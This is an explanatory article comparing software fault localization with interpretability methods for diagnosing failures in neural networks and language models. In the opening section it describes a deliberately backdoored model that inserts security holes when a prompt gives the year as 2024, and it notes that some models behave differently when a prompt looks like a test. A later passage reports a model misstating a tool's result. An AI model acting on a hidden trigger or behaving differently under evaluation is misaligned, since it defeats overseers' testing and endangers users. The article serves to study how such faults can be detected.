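# Using internal model analysis to locate and predict AI failures before deployment

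## Faults, failures and what can be read inside a model

In software engineering, fault localization means finding where a bug is in a program. Engineers run the program on many tests, note which parts are active when a test fails, and rank those parts for inspection. Interpretability is a younger field that studies the internals of neural networks, the systems behind today's AI models. Researchers record the numbers a network computes between input and output and try to work out how those numbers produce the network's behaviour. AI developers have begun to use these methods in their pre-release checks. If the methods work well enough, they could locate faults in AI models as fault localization does in programs, and they might also reveal failures before users encounter them.

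Most testing of AI models is black-box testing, in which someone supplies inputs and grades the outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a fault that such testing can miss. Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The model passes any test suite in which every prompt says 2023. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, probably because the model already behaves well on prompts without the 2024 trigger, so training on those prompts has almost nothing to correct.

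An ordinary coding request with a different date on it exposes this flaw. Finding that trigger by analysing the model's internals is much harder than recognising it once it appears. Barez and colleagues report that a simple classifier that reads the model's activations can tell triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but someone has to supply a 2024 prompt first.

Researchers built that flaw on purpose, but Barez and colleagues give several reasons ordinary models can also pass tests and fail later. Test questions leak into training data and inflate scores. Two models may reach identical answers, one by a sound method and the other by a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. Some models also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test.

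### Faults in programs and in networks

Software engineers distinguish between errors, faults and failures. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) follows the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, which defines an error as a human action (or a state of the system) that gives an incorrect result, a fault as the form the error takes in the software, and a failure as the system's inability to perform a required function within specified limits.

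A tax law might grant an allowance to anyone earning 50,000 or less, and a programmer writing software to compute the tax might type "less than" where the law needs "at most". The slip is the error, and the line of code that contains it is the fault. The failure occurs only when someone who earns exactly 50,000 files a return and loses the allowance. That income is the failure input, and a thousand tests at other incomes would pass. Khlaaf points out that software failures are systematic, whereas hardware parts also fail at random as they wear or take damage. The same income will trigger the same wrong result until someone changes the line, so the fault is worth finding.

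A tax program has a specification that determines whether the output for any valid input is right. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, argue that a learned model has no such specification. Developers use machine learning because they cannot write down what makes a good image caption, for example, and they expect some wrong answers. On a hard problem, they may be happy if 30% of the answers are correct. A wrong output from an image classifier may therefore be part of the error rate its developers accepted, whereas any wrong output from the tax program proves a bug. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) likewise treats a misclassification as a failure case that does not by itself imply a bug.

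So somebody has to set a limit. The definition in *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded* (2024) makes the choices explicit. A scoring function m grades the model's output y and the output a human would expect, y_human. The model fails under a set of conditions C when the discrepancy Δ between the two grades exceeds a threshold ε:

Δ(m(y_human), m(y) | C) > ε

The list of failures depends on the m and ε that people choose. The conditions C matter just as much to a tester, who would rather learn that a model fails on "coding requests dated 2024" than that it fails on one particular prompt.

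Some faults in machine learning are ordinary bugs. Morovati, Nikanjam and Khomh (2024), in *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software*, place the root causes in the code that builds and trains the model, in the framework underneath it, or in the training data. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019) lists coding faults such as the wrong type of network for the task, a badly chosen activation function and a miscalculated loss (the quantity that training is meant to reduce). Many of these faults make the model worse without ever crashing the program.

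In other cases every line of code is correct. While testing an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. For example, it replied in Russian to a user who was up at 3 a.m. drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, examined the model's internals and suspected a specific defect in the training data. They later found matching examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language. Training on such pairs rewards a model for guessing a user's "real" language from faint cues and answering in it.

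The model in this case learned the habit from its training data and stores it in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that then stay fixed. The fault is therefore in both the data and the weights, and a developer can try to repair either. The specification may also be at fault, if nobody decided what the model should do. Khlaaf's warning about safety applies here too: a system can meet its requirements exactly and still cause harm, and no search for faults will find that harm.

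Two complications carry over to everything that follows. A wrong output from a network does not always become a failure of the product around it. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (2020), which deals with automated driving, describes a chain in which a weakness in the network meets triggering data and produces an error, such as a falsely detected obstacle. The error may or may not lead to a failure of the car, such as needless braking. ("Error" here means a wrong output, where the software standard uses it for the original mistake.)

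The other complication is that a failure may not be the fault of any one part. Kästner and colleagues discuss a captioning system, built from three models in sequence, that described one picture as a blender sitting on top of a cake. The object detector had reported, with low confidence, a blender that was not there. The language model then generated an odd sentence, and the ranking model selected it. For another picture, correcting the detector's output by hand made the final caption worse. Repairing a faulty line in the tax program might expose a second bug that was already there, but it should never make the program as a whole less correct, a guarantee that systems with learned parts lack.

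### What researchers read inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token. These numbers are called activations, and the list is an activation vector. The weights are the same for every prompt, but the activations differ. In the vodka prompt, each word, such as "Mom", has a separate vector at each layer.

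Each number in an activation vector is the output of a single unit, and Barez and colleagues note that a single unit often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, usually directions in the space of possible activation vectors, each of which tends to correspond to one concept. If φ is the direction for "Russia" and h is the activation vector at some word, the dot product φ·h gives roughly how strongly the concept is present there. A common explanation for why single units respond to several concepts is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores many more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap slightly.

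A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that finds such directions without anyone telling it what to look for. It learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them:

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α_Mφ_M, with nearly all the α equal to zero

A person or another model then labels each feature by looking at the texts that activate it and the words it makes more likely. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report that accompanies the model, Anthropic describes a feature that most strongly affects words such as "Russia" and "Moscow". On the vodka prompt, this feature began to fire at "next", the sixth word, well before "vodka". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian.

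They also used a natural language autoencoder. One copy of the model turns an activation vector into a paragraph of text, a second copy turns the paragraph back into a vector, and training rewards the pair for recovering the original. The paragraphs are easy to read but often wrong in detail. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that a version whose training began with implausible descriptions reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal one, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The Russian explanation is credible because it agrees with the SAE feature and, above all, because the malformed data was found.

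Features show what is present at a given point. A circuit is a proposed account of how the pieces work together, drawn as a graph whose nodes are features or components of the network and whose edges are the flow of information between them. Anthropic traced one for a different failure of the same model. Testers asked the model for a calculation whose answer was 491 and rigged its code-running tool to return 492. The model reported that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, which raised suspicion of a deliberate lie. According to the graph, the model had already computed 491 while reading the question, and an "ends in 91" feature from that earlier computation outweighed the "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result. The deception features fired after the wrong report. Anthropic concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned it,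 a distinction that a list of active features could not have settled.

A probe needs labelled examples. To build one for the language fault, a researcher would collect activation vectors from prompts that led to foreign-language replies and from prompts that did not, then train a small classifier to separate them. If the classifier separates them well, the activations contain information about which prompts lead to foreign-language replies, but the model may not use that information.

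To find that out, researchers change an activation and watch the output. For the vodka prompt, this would mean subtracting the "Russia" direction at "next" and checking whether the model then replies in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar test on a rhyme. Given a first line about grabbing a carrot, the model ended the second line with "rabbit". They edited the text description of the activation at the line break so that it referred to a mouse, converted both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. This is decent evidence that the activation influences the rhyme, but it also shows that editing a direction in activation space is a much less reliable way to control behavior than editing a line of code.

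### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a method inspects a model's activations on 1,000 prompts and flags 50 as likely to fail. Testers then check all 1,000 outputs.

| | Model fails | Model is sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 945 | 950 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The method found 15 of the 20 real failures within its budget of 50 flags, a hit rate of 75%. It wrongly flagged 35 of the 980 sound cases, a false alarm rate of 3.6%. Of its 50 flags, 15 were right, a precision of 30%. Fifty prompts picked at random would contain one failure on average, so the method found 15 times as many failures as random selection would be expected to find.

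Precision depends heavily on how rare failures are. If the hit rate and false alarm rate stay the same but only 2 prompts in 1,000 fail, precision drops to about 4%, or some 24 false alarms for each real failure flagged. A hit rate is just as hard to interpret without the share of prompts the detector was allowed to flag, because flagging every prompt would catch every failure.

Coverage is the share of a system's parts or states that a set of tests has exercised. If a program has 400 branches and the tests run 320 of them, coverage is 80%, regardless of what the tests found.

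Filling in the table also requires knowing the true number of failures. In software, a programmer's eventual fix shows which lines were wrong. With AI models, researchers often plant a behaviour, as in the 2023/2024 experiment, so that they know what a method should find. Researchers don't yet know how far success on planted flaws carries over to flaws that arise by accident.

### What an internal explanation would have to do

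The position paper *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability could become a way of testing models in its own right. It describes three uses and sets a standard for each.

Repairing a known failure requires falsifiable claims, which a targeted test could prove wrong. For example, "This feature causes the Russian replies" can be tested by removing the feature and checking whether the replies stop. Lee and colleagues cite some successes, including a knee X-ray model whose predictions improved when experts corrected its intermediate concepts. They also list problems with such claims: changing one feature often alters several behaviours, the same change can work on one input but not on a similar one, and several features may seem to explain the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose between them.

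Detecting faulty reasoning behind a correct output requires claims about the model that hold when tests are repeated and when inputs are unfamiliar. For example, a model might translate "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish using *el doctor*, the masculine form. The translation is valid, since Spanish needs a gender and the English gives none, but the model may have chosen the masculine because the person is a doctor. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, a unit that fires on these sentences could stand for "doctor" or for "male", and no sentence like those in the data can show which. Only one of these interpretations implies bias. The researcher needs sentences that separate the two concepts, and an interpretation that still holds when tested on them.

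Anticipating a failure requires predictive claims. For example, even if nobody had thought of gender bias in translation, a researcher might notice that a model's directions for professions and for gender are entangled, and write test sentences about female doctors before anyone had seen such a sentence mistranslated. Lee and colleagues add that the researcher must commit to one measure of entanglement in advance, because different measures predict different failures.

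They then judge four families of methods against the standards. Two of these have not come up yet: concept bottleneck models, which must make their predictions from concepts that experts have named, and attention maps, which show how much weight a model gives each part of its input.

| Method family | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
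| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None meets all three, and none gets a clear yes for prediction. These ratings are judgements from reading the literature, so one good study could change a "maybe". The low marks for prediction fit the Russian case, where the odd reply came first and the internals then helped to explain it. To predict the failure, someone would have had to notice the "Russia" feature firing on English prompts that contain nothing Russian, write down which prompts should draw a Russian reply, and only then run them and count how many did.

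## How software fault localization works and how often it succeeds

Spectrum-based fault localization, the most studied way to locate a bug, needs only a program, its tests and a record of which statements each test runs, called a program spectrum. *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (de Souza, Chaim and Kon, 2016) traces the idea to Collofello and Cousins, who compared the paths that passing tests take through a program with the path of one failing test. Jones and colleagues later developed Tarantula, which scores each statement and colours the source code according to the scores.

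### From test runs to a ranked list

An engineer runs all the tests and notes which ones fail, while a coverage tool records the statements that each test executes. For every statement, a script then counts the failing tests that ran it (e_f) and the passing tests that ran it (e_p). If F tests failed and P tests passed overall, three well-known formulas turn these counts into a suspiciousness score:

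Tarantula = (e_f / F) / (e_f / F + e_p / P)

Ochiai = e_f / √(F × (e_f + e_p))

DStar = e_f² / (e_p + F − e_f)

The engineer sorts the statements by score and starts reading at the top. Ochiai is the easiest of the three to interpret. If we treat "this statement ran" as a prediction that the test will fail, the Ochiai score is the square root of the product of that prediction's hit rate and precision.

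Suppose the tax program, which uses "less than" where the law needs "at most", has ten tests. Four are for people who earn exactly 50,000 but differ in other details, and all four fail. The other six, one for a higher earner and five for lower earners, pass.

| Statement | Failing tests that run it (of 4) | Passing tests that run it (of 6) | Tarantula | Ochiai | DStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: set the allowance to zero | 4 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 16 |
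| B: check whether income is less than 50,000 | 4 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 2.7 |
| C: grant the full allowance | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Statement A ran in all four failing tests and one passing test. As a predictor of failure, it has a hit rate of 100% and a precision of 80%, so its score is √(1 × 0.8), or 0.89. Statement B also ran in all four failing tests, but it ran in six passing tests too, so its precision is 40% and its score is 0.63. All three formulas rank A first.

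But A is correct, and the typo is in B. The failing tests reached A because B's result led them there. Every test runs B, including those that pass, so B's record doesn't stand out. Statisticians call this confounding. B's result determines both whether A runs and whether the program fails, so running A is correlated with failure but doesn't cause it.

The same typing mistake occurred in Google's Closure Compiler, in code that formats error messages. Küçük, Henderson and Podgurski (2021), in *Improving Fault Localization by Integrating Value and Predicate Based Causal Inference Techniques*, ran the project's 6,050 tests on the faulty version, and two failed. Ochiai and DStar gave the faulty comparison the same score as 23 other items and ranked it 17th within its class. The researchers' own method, UniVal, ranked it fifth. UniVal estimates how the outcome would have changed if a variable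 or condition had taken a different value, after adjusting for the other values that influenced that variable or condition. When the researchers left the faulty comparison out of the adjustment for a nearby correct loop condition, the loop condition ranked above the faulty comparison.

### Changing the program to see what happens

Coverage data cannot distinguish a statement that caused a failure from one that merely ran. To help tell them apart, a mutation-based localization tool makes a small change to a statement, such as replacing "<" with "≤" or 0 with 1, and reruns the tests on the altered copy, called a mutant. It repeats this for many changes across the program. If changing a statement affects the failing tests but not the passing ones, the statement is suspicious.

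The Metallaxis method counts the failing tests (k_f) and passing tests (k_p) whose output changes, then applies the Ochiai formula to those counts:

Metallaxis = k_f / √(F × (k_f + k_p))

A statement gets the score of its most suspicious mutant. In the tax program, changing "<" to "≤" in B alters the output of all four failing tests and none of the passing ones, so B scores 1. Replacing the zero in A with a one alters the output of the four failing tests and also the higher earner's test, so A scores 0.89, and B, the faulty statement, now ranks first. MUSE, a stricter method, counts only tests that switch between failing and passing. Under MUSE, the change to A would not make A more suspicious, because the people in the four failing tests would still get the wrong allowance.

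This is the software equivalent of subtracting a feature from a model's activations and watching the output. The method is slow because the tests must run again for every mutant. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization Families and Their Combinations* (Zou, Liang and colleagues, 2018) measured an average of about 80 minutes per fault on a set of real Java bugs, compared with a little over three minutes for the spectrum formulas.

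Mutation can also mislead. A's score of 0.89 came from changing a correct line. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FLIMs*, call such changes interference mutants and use language models to recognise and discount them. Their method ranked a faulty element first for 96 of 395 Java faults, compared with an average of 52 for the other methods they tested. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *MBFL-DKMR*, instead treat the table of mutants and tests as a noisy signal and filter out the noise. On a later version of the same benchmark, their method ranked the fault first in 129 cases, against 103 and 85 for two earlier mutation methods.

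### Grading a ranked list

Top-n accuracy is the share of faults for which a faulty element appears among the first n in the list. The older EXAM score is the percentage of the program's elements that someone working down the list must inspect to reach a faulty one, averaged over all faults, so lower is better.

EXAM scores can make a useless list look good. Parnin and Orso (2011), in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, give the example of a faulty statement ranked 83rd in a program of 4,408 lines. That is under 2% of the program, but a programmer would have to read 82 other statements first. In a program of four million lines, the same percentage would mean reading about 75,000. Zou and colleagues prefer top-n for a similar reason. A developer looks at perhaps five or ten entries and an automatic repair tool at about 200, while EXAM depends mostly on rankings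 further down the list. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Debugging in Verification-Aware Languages Through Automated Fault Localization*, still use EXAM to compare methods for Dafny, a language whose tools check programs against written specifications.

Many statements receive identical scores, so both measures need a rule for ties. If a faulty statement is in a group of t tied statements that starts at position p, Zou and colleagues assume a random order within the group and give the faulty statement its expected rank, p + (t − 1)/2.

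### Hit rates on 357 real faults

Zou and colleagues tested eleven techniques on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects. They used real bugs because earlier work found that results on artificial ones can differ. The version they used has 357 bugs from five projects, and the average program is 138,000 lines long. Each bug comes with the developer's fix and at least one test that fails because of the bug. A statement counts as faulty if the fix changed or deleted it, and a technique succeeds if it finds at least one of the faulty statements.

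| Technique | What it uses | Top-1 | Top-5 | Top-10 | EXAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ochiai | Coverage in passing and failing tests | 4% | 31% | 44% | 3.3% |
| DStar | The same | 5% | 31% | 43% | 3.3% |
| Metallaxis | Mutants that change any output | 6% | 29% | 36% | 11.8% |
| MUSE | Mutants that flip a test's result | 7% | 16% | 19% | 30.4% |
| Slicing (by frequency) | Statements that could have affected the failure | 2% | 16% | 24% | 20.8% |
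| Stack trace | Functions active at a crash | 6% | 11% | 11% | 31.1% |
| Predicate switching | Conditions whose reversal makes a test pass | 1% | 6% | 6% | 33.1% |
| BugLocator | Words shared by bug report and code | 0% | 0% | 1% | 21.2% |
| Bugspots | Past bug fixes in each file | 0% | 0% | 0% | 46.5% |
| All combined | All of the above | 20% | 47% | 57% | 1.7% |

No single technique was very good at identifying the exact faulty statement. Spectrum formulas can't separate statements in a stretch of code with no branches, because those statements always run together and get the same score. The formulas did far better at ranking whole methods (named blocks of code in Java). Ochiai ranked a faulty method first for 26% of the faults and in the top ten for 68%.

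Some techniques are strong only on particular bugs. Ninety of the faults caused a crash, and for 22% of those, the stack trace alone ranked the faulty statement first, compared with 11% for the next best technique.

The combined technique learns from other bugs how much weight to give each score. It ranked 72 faulty statements first, three times as many as the best single technique. For methods, its top-1 accuracy was 47% and its top-10 accuracy was 76%. Combining helps because the techniques tend to succeed on different bugs. Zou and colleagues found almost no correlation between the ranks from different families of techniques. Even BugLocator, which never placed a faulty statement in the top five alone, added six top-1 hits. The learned weights also transferred to new code. When the researchers trained them on four projects and tested them on the fifth, top-1 accuracy for statements was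 19%, almost the same as when training and test bugs could come from the same project.

The combination keeps most of its benefit without mutation and predicate switching. It then takes about five minutes per fault and ranks 15% of faulty statements first, compared with about an hour and a half and 20% for the full version.

Bugspots is the only technique in the table that doesn't need a failure, so an engineer could run it before release. It ranks files by their history of bug fixes, on the theory that files with many past bugs will have more. It placed no faulty statements in the top ten. This test puts Bugspots at a disadvantage because it gives every statement in a file the same score, but the result gives some idea of how much a failing test contributes to the other techniques' results.

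All these figures depend on a test suite that already triggers the bug, and in Defects4J developers wrote those tests. *Comparing Developer-Provided to User-Provided Tests for Fault Localization and Automated Program Repair* (Just, Parnin and colleagues, 2018) found that repair tools produce fewer correct patches when they start from users' tests instead of developers'. Localization may well be less accurate too when the only evidence is a user's description of the failure.

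### Whether the list helps a programmer

Parnin and Orso gave 34 graduate students two Java programs to debug, with half an hour for each. One was a version of Tetris in which square blocks rose when rotated. The other was NanoXML, a library for reading XML files, which wrongly rejected a file. The main experiment involved 24 of the students. One group had a Tarantula list for Tetris and an ordinary debugger for NanoXML, and the other had the reverse.

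The list made little difference on average. Students with the list took 12 minutes 42 seconds on Tetris and 20:16 on NanoXML, compared with 14:14 and 22:30 for students without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. The ten strongest students, who solved both tasks, were faster on Tetris with the list (8:51 compared with 14:28), but it gave them no clear advantage on the harder NanoXML task.

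The other ten students had lists for both programs. For one group of them, the researchers secretly moved the faulty statement in Tetris down from 7th place to 35th and the one in NanoXML up from 83rd to 16th. Neither change had a significant effect, and the students with the better NanoXML list took longer. Ten people are too few to prove that rank doesn't matter, but records from the main experiment help explain the result. Students jumped around the list looking for statements that fitted a hunch, instead of reading it in order. When they skipped, they moved ten places on average.

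Reaching the faulty statement was often not enough either. Of ten students who clicked on it, only one then stopped using the tool. The others kept using it for another ten minutes on average, so most of them had apparently seen the bug without recognising it. Many asked for variable values, related tests or an explanation of why a statement was on the list.

The list had one unexpected benefit. Several students without the list, but none who used it, stopped the Tetris blocks from rising by patching the rotation code and left the real mistake (a wrong number of orientations for the square) in place.

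Two bugs in small, unfamiliar programs are weak evidence about a whole field. Tarantula's list for NanoXML was also poor, with the fault ranked 83rd, and everyone had a stack trace to start from in that task.

Xia, Bao and colleagues (2016) answered with a larger study, *“Automated Debugging Considered Harmful” Considered Harmful*, in which 36 professional developers worked on 16 real bugs from projects with up to 96,000 lines of code. Developers took 11 minutes per bug on average when the faulty statement was in the top five of the tool's list of suspect statements, 16 minutes when it was in places six to ten, and 26 minutes when they had no list. Both improvements were statistically significant. Xia and colleagues also criticise a study by Xie and colleagues for using students and artificial bugs in programs of at most 500 lines. That study had concluded that these tools could weaken programmers'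 ability to find faults.

In the professionals' study, however, the researchers made the lists without a localization method, by shuffling the statements that the tests had executed and then placing the faulty one by hand. The experiment therefore measures how much a good list helps, and the Java results show how often programmers would get one. Ochiai puts the faulty statement in the top five for 31% of faults and in the top ten for 44%, so for more than half of faults, even a ten-statement list would omit the faulty statement. Shuffled statements may also be easier to dismiss than the correct but suspicious-looking statements that a real formula ranks highly.

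The field took up some of Parnin and Orso's advice. *Revisiting the Practical Use of Automated Software Fault Localization Techniques* (Ang, Perez and colleagues, 2017) found that researchers had adopted absolute measures such as top-n and worked on making results easier to understand, but had done few new user studies. Orso worked on an interactive tool that uses a developer's feedback to guide the search, described in *Enlightened Debugging* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2018). Adoption stayed low, and in 2021 Küçük and colleagues wrote that they knew of no statistical technique precise enough, often enough, to justify widespread use in industry.

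### Language models and agents

A language model can use evidence that coverage counts leave out, such as variable names, comments and the wording of a bug report. *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization* (2026) describes two main designs. In Agentless, the model picks files, then functions, then lines, in a fixed order. Systems such as SWE-agent and OpenHands give the model a command line, an editor and search tools, and let it decide where to look.

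Hit rates have risen a lot. Shi, Yang and Chen (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, ran several recent methods on all 854 bugs in the current version of Defects4J. One method, FlexFL, collects candidates with spectrum formulas and other conventional techniques, then uses a language model to inspect and re-rank them. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the model, its first answer was correct for 626 bugs, or 73%. The best comparable figure from Zou and colleagues was 47%, for the combined technique on whole methods. The two sets of bugs are not identical, and the code and its fixes are public, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training.

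The improvement seems to come mainly from the model's reading of the code and test results, rather than from the procedure built around it. In *SemLoc* (2026), a language model writes conditions that should hold as the program runs (for example, that a list of probabilities adds up to one). The system checks these conditions during the tests and scores lines by which conditions fail. On 185 programs where at least half the covered lines tied with the faulty one, using the failed conditions alone ranked the faulty line first in 40.9% of cases, compared with 2.2% for Ochiai, which relies on coverage. Across all the programs, the full system ranked the faulty line first in 81.4% of cases. But a language model given all the same information in a single prompt scored 82.0%, and one given only the function scored 50.0%.

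*SemLoc* has the advantage of checking its top answer by trying out a patch and rerunning the tests. The tests confirmed the patch for 68.4% of its top answers, and 93.6% of those answers were correct. The model's stated confidence was a worse guide to which answers to trust.

The reader of a ranked list may now be another AI system. *SHERLOC* (Tamoyan, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports that repair agents use half their budget finding the fault before they edit anything. Shi and colleagues tested whether giving agents a ranked list helps them repair more bugs. They used six localization methods and three low-cost models on Defects4J and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems reported in Python projects. In 17 of the 18 combinations, agents with the list repaired slightly fewer bugs than agents without it. The changes ranged from a loss of 4.45 percentage points to a gain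 of 0.40, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

In 89% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, agents without a list opened a file that the official fix changes. A list got them there up to two steps sooner on average, but producing it took so much computation that the total rose in 13 of the 18 combinations. Agents also relied on the list more than Parnin and Orso's students did. When every file on it was wrong, they usually still started with one of those files. Most later found a correct file, although Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did so less than half the time on the Java bugs.

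Shi and colleagues then gave GPT-5.6 Luna perfect information, taken from the official fixes. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent repaired 73.4% of the bugs unaided, 76.2% when told exactly which functions or classes to change, and 80.0% when also given a description of the cause. The gains were larger after the researchers removed clues about location from the problem reports. The agent then repaired 68.4% unaided, 73.0% with the location and 81.4% with the cause as well. On a harder set of bugs whose fixes span almost four files on average, describing the cause added nothing. The descriptions may also have revealed part of the correct fix, because the model that wrote them had seen it, though it was instructed not to reveal it.

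This may be why SHERLOC, which passes on its diagnosis together with the locations, looks more helpful. Tamoyan and colleagues report an average gain of 5.95 points on SWE-bench Verified. However, they average the best SHERLOC result in each setting, so a user who had to choose one version in advance should expect a smaller gain. Still, the agents' results fit what the students asked for in 2011, an explanation of why a line was suspicious.

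A bug does not always have a single correct location. Shi and colleagues looked at bugs that the same model had repaired successfully more than once. In 39% of these cases on SWE-bench Verified and 45% on Defects4J, the successful patches changed different lines. Between a fifth and nearly a third of the official fixes only add new code, so there is no existing line to call faulty. A benchmark that accepts only the official location will sometimes count a localizer as wrong for naming another place where the bug could be fixed.

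## Locating the source of a failure inside a neural network

*DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) was the first to apply software fault localization to neural networks. It ranks neurons, the individual units whose outputs are the network's activations, using the same suspiciousness formulas that rank statements in a program.

### Ranking neurons instead of statements

Because a neuron computes a number for every input, rather than either running or not running as a program statement does, DeepFault counts a neuron as active when its activation is above a set threshold. The method runs a trained image classifier on labelled test images and records four counts for each neuron, which are how often it was active and inactive on images the network classified correctly, and the same for images it misclassified. It then uses one of three formulas, Tarantula, Ochiai or DStar, to turn these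 counts into a score.

Suppose a network that reads handwritten digits is tested on 1,000 images of a 3 and misreads 50 of them. One neuron is active on 45 of the misread images and on 190 of the other 950. The neuron's activity predicts failure with a hit rate of 90% and a precision of 19%, so its Ochiai score is √(0.90 × 0.19), or about 0.41.

DeepFault scores only neurons in the hidden layers, which lie between the input and the output. It breaks ties in favor of neurons in deeper layers. It then selects the top k neurons rather than just one, because many neurons contribute to each decision.

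A programmer can read a suspicious line and perhaps see the mistake, but nobody can do that with a neuron. DeepFault instead uses the suspicious neurons to make new test images. It takes an image that the network classifies correctly and calculates, for each pixel u, how much a small change in that pixel would raise the activation φₙ of each suspicious neuron n. It averages the results:

g_u = (1/k) × Σ ∂φₙ/∂u

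The algorithm multiplies this average gradient by a step size and adds the result to the pixel. This is gradient ascent, which changes the image in the direction that increases the neurons' average activation fastest. The algorithm limits the change to 10% of the pixel's range and keeps the value within the bounds of a real image. The new image looks almost the same to a person. If the network misclassifies it, the tester has found an input that causes a failure.

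Eniser and colleagues tried this on six small networks. Three read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and were 95% to 96.6% accurate. The other three sorted small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes, such as dogs and cars, and were 70% to 76% accurate. For comparison, the researchers also altered images to excite randomly chosen neurons, spread across the layers in roughly the same proportions as the suspicious ones. The table gives the networks' accuracy on the altered images when k was 10. The networks had classified all the images correctly before the change, so lower numbers mean more new failures.

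| Network | Tarantula | Ochiai | DStar | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 | 23% | 20% | 23% | 75% |
| MNIST 2 | 40% | 23% | 26% | 86% |
| MNIST 3 | 13% | 13% | 13% | 87% |
| CIFAR 1 | 20% | 16% | 90% | 79% |
| CIFAR 2 | 47% | 47% | 100% | 84% |
| CIFAR 3 | 62% | 88% | 92% | 91% |

Tarantula and Ochiai did significantly better than random selection on both datasets. DStar did so only on the digits. On the photographs, it mostly picked neurons in early layers, and exciting them rarely changed the classification.

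### Whether the suspicious neurons are at fault

Eniser and colleagues conclude that the highest-ranked neurons are insufficiently trained and contribute to the network's errors. Their random baseline shows that exciting these neurons changes the network's answer more often than exciting random ones. But exciting a neuron with no defect could have the same effect, so the baseline doesn't establish their conclusion.

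DeepFault ranks neurons separately for each class. For images of a 3, the neurons most active in failures will probably include some that help the network recognise an 8, since a 3 that looks like an 8 is easy to misread. If the algorithm alters a clear 3 to excite those neurons, the network may well answer "8". Yet the neurons may be working correctly, like the correct statement that ranked first in the tax program.

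The size of the advantage is also hard to interpret. Exciting one random neuron (k = 1) cut accuracy on the digits to between 39% and 59%, while exciting ten left it higher, at 75% to 87%. This is likely because random neurons push pixels in conflicting directions, which makes their average gradient weak. Suspicious neurons tend to activate together. Eniser and colleagues found that images made to excite the top few also excited the next few on the list. Some of DeepFault's advantage at k = 10 may therefore come from choosing neurons that activate together.

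A better control would be a set of neurons that fire together and strongly influence the output but are not associated with errors. Another would be an ordinary adversarial attack, which follows the gradient of the network's final answer and needs no ranking of neurons. The experiment also has no known fault to find, so it cannot give a hit rate to compare with the share of Java bugs for which Ochiai ranked a faulty statement in the top ten.

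The ranking also depends on the formula. On the Java bugs, Ochiai and DStar had almost identical hit rates, but in the table above they differ by as much as 74 percentage points on the same network. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* found that Ochiai and another formula, Barinel, mostly selected the same neurons, while Tarantula selected a distinct set, particularly in convolutional networks (a common design for images). The paper's own method and DeepFault also selected significantly different neurons in those networks. Without an independent record of the fault, researchers cannot directly tell which list is right.

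### Swapping activations between two runs

Activation patching tests more directly whether a part of the model affects the output. A researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies an activation from one run into the other, and measures how the output changes. This makes the method closer to mutation-based localization than to the spectrum formulas.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, describe a version called causal tracing, which other researchers had developed to find where a language model keeps facts. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", one model assigns a probability of 0.923 to "Seattle". The procedure is as follows:

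1. Run the model on the sentence and save the activation vector for every token at every layer.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors that represent "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one token and one layer, put back the vector saved from the clean run. Let the remaining layers compute as usual.
4. Record how much of the lost probability returns, then repeat for every other token and layer.

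The effect of restoring the vector v at token t and layer ℓ is

effect(t, ℓ) = p(Seattle | noisy subject, v restored) − p(Seattle | noisy subject)

A large effect means the restored vector carries enough information to bring the answer back. Researchers often restore several adjacent layers at once, so the map is somewhat imprecise. They can also reverse the procedure and insert a corrupted vector into a clean run. If the answer doesn't change, either it didn't depend on that vector or the model could get the same information elsewhere.

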